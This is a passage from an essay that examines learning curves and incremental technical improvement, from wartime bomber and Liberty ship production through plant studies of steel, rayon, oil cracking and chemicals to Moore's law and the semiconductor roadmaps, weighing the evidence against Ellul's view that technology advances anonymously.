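The difference mattered more once factories were building bombers by the thousand. Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, which made the B-17. The five aeroplanes it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe, and by August 1944 the average was 15,316. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the monthly figures gives a fall of 27.9 per cent per doubling and accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation. But monthly output also rose from 5 aeroplanes to a peak of 362, so Smith's argument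 about scale could explain the same figures. Boeing then cut production to make room for a newer bomber, and in December 1944 each airframe took 21,357 hours, 39 per cent more than in August, although the plant had more experience than ever.

Measuring labour hours also makes the curve look steeper. Hours per airframe fell by 89 per cent, but Boeing's price to the government fell by only 40 per cent, from $242,200 when deliveries of the B-17E began to $144,824 when those of the B-17G ended. Materials made up most of the cost of an aeroplane, and later models also carried more armament.

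### Arrow and learning by doing

In the 1950s Robert Solow and other economists showed that accumulating machines could not account for the rise in output over the previous two centuries. Technological progress had to make up the difference. As Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, they represented this progress as a function of time, so technology in their equations improved every year regardless of what anyone did.

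In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow called the projection of trends "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that governments cannot act on a trend. He proposed instead that people learn by trying to solve the problems that come up in production, so productivity depends on how much an industry has already done. His examples included Wright's aeroplanes and a Swedish ironworks that had improved for years without new investment.

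Arrow adapted Wright's curve into a theory of growth. He thought that people learn less and less from repeating the same task, but that new machines keep bringing new problems to solve, so he measured experience by cumulative investment, the total of all machines ever installed. In his model, each new machine is built with everything its makers know at the time and needs fewer workers than the last, while machines already in use stay as they were. A firm that buys a machine therefore adds to a stock of experience that benefits other firms without their paying for it, so Arrow concluded that competitive firms would invest too little.

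In this model, technology advances as a by-product of ordinary business, without anyone having to intend it. The model suits Ellul's account of thousands of improvers very well, but Arrow knew he was simplifying. He ended by noting that societies have created education and research to make learning faster, and that a fuller model would include them. In *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, Solow later added a separate process of discrete innovations to learning by doing, which he identified with continuous improvement.

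The curve appealed to people outside economic theory for a more practical reason. Mishina observes that anyone using it can estimate the cost of every future unit from the initial cost and the learning rate, without knowing what managers will decide about the pace of production. The formula fitted data from shipyards, machine-tool makers, chemical plants and semiconductor factories. The Boston Consulting Group built business strategy on it in 1972, and governments have used it to justify subsidies meant to push a young industry "down its learning curve", as with solar panels. The formula is convenient because it requires no information about inventors or research spending, but for the same reason a good fit cannot show that inventors and researchers contributed nothing.

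### The Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels of a standard design. The first ones took over a million hours of labour each, and within about two years the yards had roughly halved that. Because several yards were building nearly the same ship, economists could compare how the yards learned, as if in an experiment.

Allan Searle, a government statistician, published the first analysis in 1945 and found that labour hours fell by roughly 12 to 24 per cent with each doubling of a yard's output. The rate varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, take this as a sign that the quality of management mattered. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the gains to organisations and individuals learning from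 production, and the Liberty ships became a standard example of Arrow's theory.

But the yards were also acquiring cranes, buildings and other equipment as they gained experience. Without good figures for equipment, a statistician who relates labour hours to ships built will attribute to experience savings that came from the equipment. Peter Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used better records of the yards' investment from the National Archives and found that including them changed the estimated learning rate. He also found records of the ships' quality, which indicated that the yards had achieved part of the measured gain by building worse ships.

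Lafond and colleagues summarise Thompson's result as showing that learning by doing had been greatly overestimated and that most of the rise in labour productivity came from more capital. On that reading, less than half of the apparent learning remains, and allowing for the loss of quality reduces it a little further. The remaining learning need not have come only from each yard's own experience. Thompson and Rebecca Thornton later extended the data to 57 types of ship and found that yards could also gain appreciably from one another's experience, although the result depended on how they measured it.

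Researchers had also claimed that the yards quickly forgot what they learned, so only recent experience was useful. Thompson went back to the archives and, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), estimated that forgetting was far slower than earlier studies had reported and perhaps did not happen at all. Wartime yards lost and hired workers constantly. If productivity did not fall when workers left, much of the knowledge must have been in the equipment, the layout of the yard and the standard procedures. Ellul could fairly say that most of the shipbuilders were replaceable once somebody had designed the procedures.

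### The same curve without any learning

Better archives can supply the missing figures for cranes, but Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out a deeper problem in 1979. He showed that an experience curve can appear even if experience does nothing to lower costs. Suppose a factory's output grows at a constant rate g, while its unit cost falls at a constant rate a for some unrelated reason, such as better machine tools from another industry.

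1. Output at time t is q × e^(gt), where q is the output at the start.
2. Adding up all past output gives a cumulative total, Z, of (q/g) × e^(gt). It grows at the same rate as output.
3. Unit cost at time t is c × e^(−at), where c is the cost at the start.
4. Step 2 can be turned round to give e^(gt) = gZ/q. Raising both sides to the power −a/g gives e^(−at) = (gZ/q)^(−a/g).
5. Putting this into step 3 gives cost = constant × Z^(−a/g).

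The last line is Wright's formula, with b equal to a/g, so the "learning rate" here depends only on the ratio of two unrelated rates, outside progress and output growth. If output doubles every two years and outside progress cuts cost by 20 per cent over the same two years, the factory will show an exact 80 per cent curve. If output doubles every year and outside progress is unchanged, the same factory will show a learning rate of only 11 per cent per doubling.

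Forecasters have linked falling costs both to cumulative output and to time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts Wright's law, which uses output, with a generalisation of Moore's law for microchips, in which cost falls exponentially with time. When output grows at a steady rate, the two models fit equally well, so the fit can't show whether producing more would have lowered the cost sooner.

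William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, added the customers in 2014. When a product gets cheaper people buy more of it, so a low cost leads to high output as well as the other way round. His model, as Lafond and colleagues set it out, has one equation for cost and one for demand:

cost = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

quantity demanded = constant × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

Here b is the true effect of experience and a is the rate of progress from outside. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons of its own, such as rising incomes, and ε (the elasticity of demand) measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Nordhaus assumed that price equals cost and that output grows steadily, so that cumulative output grows at the same rate. An economist who then plots cost against cumulative output, and reads off the slope, will measure:

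measured exponent = (a + bd) ÷ (d + aε)

If there is no outside progress, a is zero and the formula gives b, the true effect. If experience has no effect and buyers ignore the price, it gives a/d, which is Sahal's result. Between these cases, the error can be large. Suppose that outside progress cuts cost by 5 per cent a year, demand would grow by 10 per cent a year at constant prices, a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 1 per cent, and the true b is 0.1. The measured exponent is then 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24 per cent when the true one is less than 7 per cent.

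The error nearly always makes the measured exponent too high. Algebra shows that outside progress has this effect whenever b × ε is less than one, and the model has no steadily growing solution otherwise. The measured slope combines four unknown quantities, so none of them can be worked out from it. Economists call this an identification problem. Thompson made a similar point in 2012 with a simulation in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances, yet experience still appeared to reduce it.

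Including time as well as experience in the calculation usually fails to separate their effects. Cumulative output adds up all past production, which smooths out the good and bad months, so its logarithm rises almost in a straight line over time. No statistical method can reliably separate two causes that always move together. In Nordhaus's own data, adding a time trend changed some of the estimated exponents by more than a factor of ten.

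### The war as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues looked for a case in which buyers cared little about price and output did not grow steadily, and American arms production between 1940 and 1945 nearly met both conditions. The fighting determined what the army needed. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the industrial effort, set three criteria for placing contracts, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included. Output also rose steeply and then fell. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Monthly output reached 400 in September and had dropped far below that by the spring of 1944, but the labour hours per car kept falling.

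They assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 products or plants, mostly aircraft, with some ships and a group of Ford vehicles whose records came from the company's archive. The second has one early and one late unit cost for each of 523 military products of all kinds, which Greenwald found in a formerly secret handbook in the National Archives. The third is a set of price indices for War Department contracts. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with the growth of cumulative output and how much with the passage of time. The table gives their preferred estimates, with the exponents converted into learning rates.

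| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to experience | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 7% | 46% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concluded that, overall, experience and outside progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions". On the labour data alone, a calculation that leaves out the time trend can reproduce Wright's 20 per cent fall per doubling. Once both experience and time were included, monthly output made almost no difference, so scale does not seem to have been the hidden cause of the savings. Mishina had rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings at Boeing's B-17 plant, but the M-20 and most of the other products did not follow the same pattern as the B-17.

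The equal split averages rather different results. Experience accounts for the largest share of the fall in labour hours, but Thompson's work on the shipyards makes that measure suspect, because new equipment saves labour while adding a cost of its own. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs, and Lafond and colleagues mention the build-up of capital as a possible reason. On the two measures of money cost, which leave less room for this error, experience accounts for 40 and 46 per cent of the fall.

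The contract prices are also the weakest of the three sets. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the data were too few to rule out the original estimate. They left out the Quartermaster's branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose. American firms had been making these goods in quantity for years, so the war cannot have doubled their cumulative output many times.

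Other assumptions change the split between experience and the time trend, but both still contribute. Nobody knows exactly how many aeroplanes or shells each industry had made before 1940, and a higher guess means fewer doublings during the war, which tends to reduce the share credited to experience. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the time trend's share cannot exceed about 70 per cent unless the guesses are implausible. They had no monthly figures for research and development, which grew quickly during the war and could have inflated the estimates for both experience and the time trend. So experience, or something that grew along with it, probably accounted for between a third and two thirds of the fall in cost.

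### Steps and people behind the curve

Costs that fall as output rises don't by themselves show who improved a technology, because research may grow along with output. Lafond and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish workers learning on the job from research whose budget rises with production. In the chemical industry, researchers led by Gavin Sinclair found in 2000 that the products whose costs followed their experience curves most closely were those for which the firm had run specific research projects on the process. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* allows for the possibility that cumulative production indicates how much profit there is to make, and so how hard people try to improve the product. Even on the factory floor, much of the improvement was deliberate. American aircraft plants that ran short of capacity during the war changed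 their production methods, sent work out to other firms and campaigned against absenteeism.

The time trend does not isolate small, anonymous improvements either. It includes everything that made a product cheaper for reasons unrelated to the number already built, which could be a famous invention in another industry or a thousand small ones. Dividing the gain between experience and time separates improvements by their source, regardless of their size.

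The smoothness of the curve also does not show that the steps were small. In the worked example, the factory saves 5,243 hours per aeroplane between the 64th and the 128th. It could do this through 64 adjustments of about 82 hours each, or by installing one new riveting jig halfway through. An economist fitting a straight line to both histories might get a similar slope. Boeing's figures are also averages over all the airframes delivered in a month, and the plant was changing many operations at once, so a sudden improvement in any one of them would barely show.

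The wartime curves leave out the large design changes that came before mass production, because of how the government and the manufacturers organised the work. Boeing entered its first model of the B-17 in an army competition in 1935 and lost after the aeroplane crashed on its first official test flight. It went on improving the engines, speed and altitude through a series of small batches, 134 aeroplanes in all. Then it froze the basic design with the B-17E and built 6,847 more that differed mainly in their armament. The fall from 142,837 hours was measured only on those later aeroplanes. In Usher's terms, the curve covers only part of his last stage, critical revision and development. It also counts only labour, so a bomber that flew higher but took twice the labour to build would appear as a step backwards. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee found in 2014 that many technologies had improved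 considerably before anyone sold a unit, when producers had no commercial experience to learn from.

Lafond and colleagues concluded from the half of the gain associated with experience that a large new source of demand is likely to bring costs down faster. This is awkward for Ellul's thesis, because in this case identifiable people created the demand. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aeroplanes a year, and in July 1940 the War Department sent Boeing a letter of intent for 512 B-17Es, more than three times as many B-17s as the company had built or had on order until then.

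## A steelworks, rayon plants and a car factory: small changes inside existing plants

The smooth cost curves of the wartime factories could have come from one new riveting jig or a thousand small adjustments. To find out which, economists have studied single plants whose owners kept detailed records for many years. Plants that kept the same main equipment are the most useful, because a large invention usually reaches a factory as new equipment. If such a plant keeps improving, most of the gain must have come from smaller changes.

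### Horndal and the mini mill

The best-known example is a steelworks at Horndal in central Sweden. In 1961 the Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported that its output per hour of work had grown by about 2 per cent a year for some fifteen years, or about 35 per cent in total, although its owners had made no major investment. This is the ironworks that Arrow cited a year later, and economists came to call growth of this kind the Horndal effect.

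Genberg's 1992 study of the company's archives found a longer and faster rise in productivity, of 2.5 per cent a year from 1927 to 1952, or about 85 per cent in all. Horndal also interests researchers on ageing. Most studies of individual workers find that productivity peaks between the ages of 30 and 50, but the record at Horndal suggests that a whole workforce may keep improving past that age.

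A steelworks that made "no major investment" could still have spent a good deal. A stronger crane motor or a better gauge wouldn't count as major, but twenty-five years of such purchases add up. The period also began before the Depression and ended in the boom after the war. A steelworks needs nearly as many people when it is half busy as when it is full, so fuller order books could account for part of the rise.

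*Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity* studies a steel mini mill, where the causes were easier to separate. The mill's capital and product did not change, and it used its inputs in fixed proportions, so the managers could not get more steel by, say, adding workers to the same amount of raw material. Output still doubled in twelve years, or nearly 6 per cent a year. The study attributes the gain to the mill standing idle less often, completing more rounds of production in a given time, and getting more steel out of each round. These three gains multiply, so a rise of only 26 per cent in each would have doubled output.

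Some of the gain came from investment and from an incentive plan for the workers. The study attributes the large remainder to experimentation, or "tweaking". This argument by elimination is open to Arrow's complaint about time trends, but the product and most of the equipment had not changed, which left few other explanations. One conclusion is that a plant's capacity is not well defined, since nobody could have said at the start how much this mill would be able to produce.

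A plant can also improve for years because the firm spent money at the beginning. Jovanovic (1995) points out that when firms introduce a process, they train the workforce, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running, and that this effort has a lasting effect on productivity. He thinks much of what looks like free learning is the return on that investment. He does not think it explains everything, because there are too many examples of learning in factories and experiments. The explanation is less convincing for Horndal, where the growth lasted a quarter of a century, than for a new assembly line in its first year.

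### Du Pont's rayon and cellophane

Few researchers have had better records of a firm's costs than Hollander had for *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965). Du Pont, the American chemical company, gave him free access to all its detailed cost data, and much of its investment data, for making rayon, an artificial silk. The data covered several plants over thirty years, and he could also question the people who had run the plants.

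The cost of a pound of rayon can fall without any new method, for instance when a larger plant spreads its fixed costs over more output. Hollander therefore estimated the contributions of technical change and economies of scale separately, then examined how much different types of technical change had saved. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the productivity gains. Economists usually cite the book for its conclusion that minor changes together cut costs more than major ones did. Hollander also studied how technical change was related to investment, which matters for Horndal because many small improvements need a little new equipment.

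Du Pont had not invented the process that these plants improved. Mueller's *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product and Process Innovations* (1962) describes how the company tried and failed to develop its own method of making artificial silk during the First World War. It then tried to buy the only American producer of viscose rayon but thought the price too high. In 1919 it obtained exclusive rights to the technology of a French group, the Comptoir des Textiles Artificiels, in return for a 40 per cent share in a new joint company. By 1948 rayon brought in $102 million, about a tenth of Du Pont's sales.

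Mueller examined twenty-five of Du Pont's most important innovations between 1920 and 1950. Eighteen were new products, of which Du Pont invented five by itself, including nylon, and shared in inventing a sixth. The other seven were improvements to existing products or processes, and Du Pont invented five of them. Mueller concluded that the company had been better at improving products and processes than at discovering new products. The largest research organisation in its industry looks rather like Ellul's picture of technology, with salaried staff refining what others began.

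The resemblance has limits. Mueller chose innovations for their commercial importance, so his improvements were big ones. One of them, Duco lacquer, reduced the time needed to finish a car from days to hours. It came out of an accident on 4 July 1920, when a power cut left a barrel of solution for photographic film standing for two days. The researchers found that the solution had become thin enough to carry a lot of pigment. Mueller's list also leaves out the many smaller changes that a company makes every year. He suspected that the number of these had risen with Du Pont's research budget, which grew from under $1 million a year around 1920 to $38 million in 1950. Major inventions had not increased as fast as the budget.

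His figures for cellophane show that Du Pont spent most of its research money after it had found a way to make the film moistureproof. Du Pont bought the North and Central American rights to this transparent film from another French company. In 1924 it hired one researcher, with a budget of between $5,000 and $10,000, to find a moistureproofing method, and by 1927 it had one. All technical work on improving the film and its production cost $32,048 in 1925 and 1926 together. Between 1924 and 1950 the company spent $24.4 million on cellophane research and technical development, almost 99 per cent of it after 1929.

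The budget for 1935 was $588,372. About 66 per cent went on improving the product and the process, 26 per cent on chemical control, 7 per cent on additions to the product line and nothing on fundamental research. So refining cellophane cost far more than the breakthrough that had made it useful. In Arrow's model, improvement is a free by-product of making things, but Du Pont's managers budgeted for it year by year.

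Some of this work was meant to block competitors and did not improve cellophane. In the early 1930s Du Pont spent $19,503 looking for other materials that would keep moisture out equally well, so that it could patent them before a competitor found them. The project led to thirteen patent applications. This work contradicts Ellul's assumption that small technical steps all serve efficiency.

Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on Mueller's paper, questioned whether anyone should be counting inventions. He called them arbitrarily defined large jumps in certain kinds of knowledge, most of it patentable, and thought they might account for only a small fraction of the total growth of knowledge. He suggested that it would be better to study the whole stock of useful knowledge and what makes it grow, but admitted that economists had no satisfactory way to measure that.

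### Petroleum cracking: a better process or a new one

Part of this difficulty can be avoided in oil refining, because the labour, fuel and oil a plant uses can be measured in place of counting inventions. Refiners make petrol from the heavier parts of crude oil by cracking, or splitting large molecules into smaller ones. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) covers the industry from its first commercially successful cracking process, in 1913, to 1955.

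William Burton, a refinery manager at Standard Oil of Indiana, developed that first process. It heated the oil under pressure in a vessel that workers had to shut down every day or so for cleaning. In the early 1920s several firms introduced continuous processes, including Tube and Tank. In 1936 the French inventor Eugene Houdry added a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. Fluid Catalytic Cracking, which followed in 1942, used a powdered catalyst that behaved like a liquid, and separate vessels for cracking the oil and cleaning the catalyst.

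Enos divided the progress of each process into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, which covers every improvement after that. Since refiners tended to replace an old process as soon as a better one was available, he could compare the old process at its best with the first plant of its successor. He measured output by how much transport the petrol could provide, so petrol that took a vehicle further counted for more.

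The table gives his figures for the inputs needed for a fixed amount of transport, with the Houdry process of 1938 set at 100. The last row applies the log share to these figures to show how much of the fall from 1913 to 1955 took place while refiners were improving a process they already had.

| Process | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, first plant, 1913 | 1,190 | 993 | 209 | 244 |
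| Burton, improved, 1922 | 194 | 538 | 129 | 189 |
| Tube and Tank, first plant, 1922 | 262 | 434 | 138 | 130 |
| Tube and Tank, improved, 1938 | 94 | 310 | 80 | 70 |
| Houdry, 1938 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluid, first plant, 1942 | 17 | 228 | 74 | 62 |
| Fluid, improved, 1955 | 8.5 | 76 | 54 | 93 |
| Log share of improvement | 71% | 80% | 99% | 49% |

Enos concluded that refiners appeared to save more by improving a process than by replacing it, and the log shares support this for every input except capital. The exception is doubtful because he recorded capital in current dollars, and building a refinery cost more than four times as much in 1955 as in 1913. Correcting for this with his own construction cost index raises improvement's share of the fall in capital from 49 to 77 per cent.

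The figures probably understate improvement a little. Enos had none for the Houdry process after 1938, so any gains refiners made by improving it between then and 1942 appear as gains from replacing it. But the beta phase also includes more than small changes. Enos counted larger units, advances made by other industries, and growing skill in operating the plant. Building a refinery several times the size of the last one may take no new idea, but it is hardly a minute adjustment in Ellul's sense. Enos did not say how much each of the three contributed.

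Surprisingly, each new process at first used more of some inputs than the one it replaced. The first Tube and Tank plant needed 35 per cent more labour and slightly more oil than an improved Burton plant, but less fuel and capital. Sixteen years later the same process used less than half the labour of the best Burton plants. Houdry's process also started out using more labour, oil and capital than the one it displaced, though only a third as much fuel. Only the Fluid process cut labour sharply from the start, to about a sixth of the Houdry level, but its first plant burned more than twice as much fuel.

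*Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that in 1942 the Fluid process was no more profitable to run than its competitors, so an accountant at the time might have seen little reason to change. Its potential became clear only over the next fifty years, through a series of improvements, none of which equalled the original idea. The log share does not credit the first plant for the room its design left for later savings, and that room may have been the inventor's main contribution.

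The old processes also seem to have been running out of room for improvement. The Burton process cut the labour it needed by about 18 per cent a year in its first nine years, Tube and Tank by about 6 per cent a year over sixteen years, and Fluid by about 5 per cent a year over the thirteen years to 1955. Burton's early gains were probably easy to make because his plant was the first of its kind. If refiners had only kept improving batch plants that had to stop for cleaning, it is hard to see how they could have reached a level 23 times lower than Burton's best. These figures fit Mokyr's view that small improvements need an occasional radical change, even though the small improvements accounted for most of the measurable saving.

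### Which way the improvements went

Enos also asked whether refiners had saved most on the inputs that were becoming more expensive. Refinery wages rose more than eightfold between 1915 and 1955, while the prices of fuel and raw material rose only two- or threefold. When refiners improved an existing process, they cut labour by a larger proportion than any other input, except for fuel in the Fluid process. Switching to a new process, however, saved a smaller proportion of labour than of the other inputs in six of nine comparisons.

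Enos cautiously suggested that prices partly guide improvement, but that for radically new processes it is "probably the technological factors that are governing". He had data on four processes, and once he left labour out, the prices of the other inputs only sometimes predicted the direction of improvement.

If that account is right, Ellul's claim that the existing state of technique determines what comes next fits the large steps better than the small ones on which he based it. The small steps were aimed at saving labour because labour was becoming more expensive, and wages depend on unions, employers, the demand for workers and the law as much as on machinery. Refinery managers chose to ask for fewer hours of labour per gallon, and would have asked for something else if oil had become expensive and workers cheap, although nobody decided that refining should become a business with hardly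 any operators.

### Who made the improvements

The names of the cracking processes are a poor guide to who thought of them. Joseph Adams, an independent inventor, thought of continuous cracking in about 1909, but the process was named after Holmes and Manley, the Texas Company executives who developed it commercially. Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis had the same general idea in the same year, and the brothers Walter and Roy Cross followed in 1915. Enos found their four inventions very similar. None of the four seems to have been indispensable, so Ellul's point about simultaneous invention holds here.

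The rewards varied even more than the credit. Jesse Dubbs received $25,000. His son Carbon, who added a way of recirculating the uncracked oil and helped put the process into practice, received his salary and about $17.5 million. Burton received a salary and a bonus of $433,333. Enos noticed that inventors who also helped apply their ideas did better, but warned that he had too few cases to be sure.

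Houdry spent his own fortune on the study of catalysts and was the only one of the independent inventors to direct the work all the way to a commercial plant. Enos wrote that this step "most savored of the heroic". The large oil companies outside Houdry's group could either pay to use his process or find their own, so Standard Oil of New Jersey led a group of them in an effort to get round his patents. That effort produced the next step, the Fluid process, within about six years, although an independent consultant, W. W. Odell, held the original patent on the fluidised bed.

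By the 1940s company laboratories were doing most of the inventing. The research department of Socony-Mobil, one of the companies that had backed Houdry, made the improvements that turned his process into a continuous one, with help from Houdry's own firm. No individual got credit for them, and the patents went to the employers. Enos wrote, "Invention in the petroleum industry had become institutionalized". This is the clearest case so far of the anonymity Ellul described. The anonymity resulted from employment contracts, and the work was directed from above more than that of Adams or Odell had been.

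### Knowledge that stayed in the car factory

Research departments keep written records, but it is less obvious what happens to what production-line workers learn. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied this at a major car maker's assembly plant, where cars pass through hundreds of separate processes. They asked how the plant acquired its knowledge as defects fell, and where that knowledge ended up.

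Workers were an important channel through which the plant learned, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Suppose a worker notices that a door seal keeps slipping because a clip is badly placed. She could learn to press harder at that point, but that would help only while she was at the station. If she reports the problem and an engineer moves the clip, the seal stops slipping for everyone who works there afterwards.

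Thompson's study of the Liberty ships had pointed the same way. At the car plant, Levitt and colleagues could examine learning at individual processes. Jovanovic mentions that individuals who repeat a task sometimes improve by only a few per cent, whereas groups assembling airframes have improved tenfold. Groups can improve more partly because they can store a good idea in their equipment and instructions and move on to the next problem.

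As in the shipyards, the workers were largely replaceable, but that depended on people whose job was to count defects, trace them to a process and change it. Without those people, a factory with the same workers on the same line might have kept much less of what the workers found out.

### Improvement that came from research

In some plants the useful knowledge did not come from production. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, calculated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American company. They then used the company's cost and research records and talked to its staff to find out why some costs had fallen much faster than others.

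The closest fits were with specific initiatives, above all research on the production process. The chemists who did that research had generally not got their ideas from running the plant, and production problems had not usually prompted it. On a graph, the result looked like learning by doing, but most of the work behind it had been done in a laboratory.

*What's Experience Got to Do With It?* also offers a reason why past output and falling costs still go together. Past output was related to the output the company expected in future, and expected output affects whether research is worth paying for. In an invented example, a research project costs $100,000 and would save 10 cents per kilogram. If the company expects to sell 5 million kilograms of a chemical, the project would save $500,000. If it expects to sell 200,000 kilograms, the project would save only $20,000 and would not be worth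 funding. Research therefore goes to the products that already sell well, and their costs fall the most.

The car maker and the chemical company got their ideas from different sources, but in both somebody was responsible for finding improvements, and that person chose problems mostly for commercial reasons. This matters more to Ellul's larger argument than the size of the gains. A small saving on a popular chemical is the sort of anonymous step he had in mind, yet the company could have predicted fairly well which products would get such savings.

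### Suggestion schemes

Ellul's factory example, the suggestion box, lies between these two. The idea comes from a worker, as it often did at the car plant, and a manager decides whether to adopt it. Ellul gave no figures for how much such boxes achieved, and good evidence on them is harder to find than evidence on whole plants. Firms with suggestion schemes can count the suggestions they receive and estimate what the adopted ones save. But the estimates usually come from the people who run the scheme, and they do not show how many of the ideas workers would have passed on to a foreman anyway.

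The plant studies provide only indirect evidence about suggestion boxes. A fair test would compare similar plants with and without a box, or the same plant before and after it introduced one. The car factory's experience suggests that what workers notice can be valuable when the firm has a way of acting on it. At the mini mill, an incentive plan accounted for some of the growth in output, so rewards can make a difference, but that plan paid workers to produce more steel rather than to suggest ideas.

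If Ellul was right that the suggestion box exists to give workers an interest in their work, management could consider a scheme successful even if it improved no machines, and a large number of suggestions would be weak evidence that technology was growing through them. His two uses of the example are therefore in tension. To know whether the box adds to technical progress, we would have to look at what the engineers changed after reading the suggestions.

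## Microchips and solar panels: steady improvement and who steered it

Managers at the chemical company that Sinclair and colleagues studied could choose which product got a research project. Nobody managed the whole microchip or solar industry, in which many firms in several countries competed. Yet the number of components on a chip and the cost of a solar panel both followed fairly smooth curves for decades. If technology grows anywhere without anyone deciding that it should, we would expect to see such growth in these two industries.

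### Moore's forecast and its revision

An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many transistors and other components made together on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the Californian chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should carry to make each component as cheap as possible. A fuller chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more components, but a flaw is also more likely to ruin it. Suppose a chip costs $1 to make however many components it carries. With 25 components and 90 per cent of chips working, each working component costs 4.4 cents. With 50 components and 80 per cent working, the cost falls to 2.5 cents. With 100 components and only 30 per cent working, it rises to 3.3 cents.

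Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He had little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. He thought manufacturers could make larger chips reliably without any fundamental research, and wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." That sentence fits Ellul's view, except that Moore also gave the effort an economic limit, saying manufacturers could raise the share of working chips as high as was "economically justified".

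By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel and the forecast had come true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore divided the growth since 1959 into three factors, which multiply to roughly 65,000. The last column of the table gives each factor's share of that growth, measured in logarithms.

| Source of the increase, 1959–1975 | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 27% |
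| Finer lines and narrower spaces between them | 32 | 31% |
| Better design of devices and circuits | 100 | 42% |

Moore attributed more of the growth in components per chip to better design than to either larger chips or finer lines. Early chips had used much of their surface for wiring and for the gaps between components, and designers had learned to fill more of it with working parts. Moore calculated the contribution of design instead of measuring it. He took the total growth from his own rule of annual doubling, divided it by the 640-fold increase that larger chips and finer lines explained, and credited "cleverness" with the rest, so any error in the other figures also affects his estimate for design.

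Moore also thought that design was nearly exhausted as a source of growth. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components about as tightly as possible, so he expected at most another fourfold gain from design. Larger chips and finer lines had produced a 640-fold gain in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) recounts that he was right about the new rate but wrong about the timing. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation caused errors in them, and the slowdown came almost at once.

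### The advances behind the curve

Moore's law, as people came to call the forecast, covers many separate improvements. Chipmakers print circuits by photolithography. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then etch away the silicon or metal that the coating leaves exposed. Lines on chips were about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 and 5 micrometres wide by 1975. Mollick attributes the gains in line width and chip area in this period more to slow, steady evolution than to any particular breakthrough. Firms expected photolithography to reach its limit by the mid-1980s, and some developed expensive replacements. Engineers kept refining the old process instead, and it stayed in use for decades after its expected end.

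Transistor designs changed more abruptly. In the 1970s at least eleven families of circuit competed, and one after another turned out to have a flaw that kept it from going beyond a certain density. By the 1980s nearly all important chips used one type, the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor. In the early 2000s manufacturers began to stretch its silicon crystal so that electrons moved through it faster. In 2007 Intel replaced the silicon-dioxide insulation with a compound of hafnium, and a few years later it switched to transistors that stand up from the surface like fins. Each of these changes was a considerable invention, but they hardly show on a graph of components per chip.

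Part of the smoothness also comes from how people drew the graph. Moore wanted to show the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically, so he left out the years 1965 to 1968, when he could find no product close to that limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read magazine articles without explaining the omission. Mollick points out that a graph that included the missing years would look much less regular. The doubling time changed too, from twelve months in the 1965 forecast to about 26 months for the memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. In Mollick's view, Moore's law is several different laws that replaced one another.

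### The roadmaps

A chipmaker cannot print finer lines without better lenses, purer chemicals and more precise machines, and it buys most of these from other companies. A lens maker has no reason to spend years on a better lens unless several chipmakers will want it at the same time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Christophe Lécuyer's history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry largely for this reason. They also established the national and international technology roadmaps.

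The American chip industry's trade association organised the first national roadmap in the early 1990s. Later in the decade, associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined an international edition, which they kept up until 2016. Committees of engineers looked about fifteen years ahead and listed, for each generation of chips, the line width, the purity of materials, the accuracy of alignment and hundreds of other values that manufacturers would need. They coloured each value to show whether a way to reach it was ready for production, known but unproven, or unknown. Suppliers could see what their customers would want to buy and in which year.

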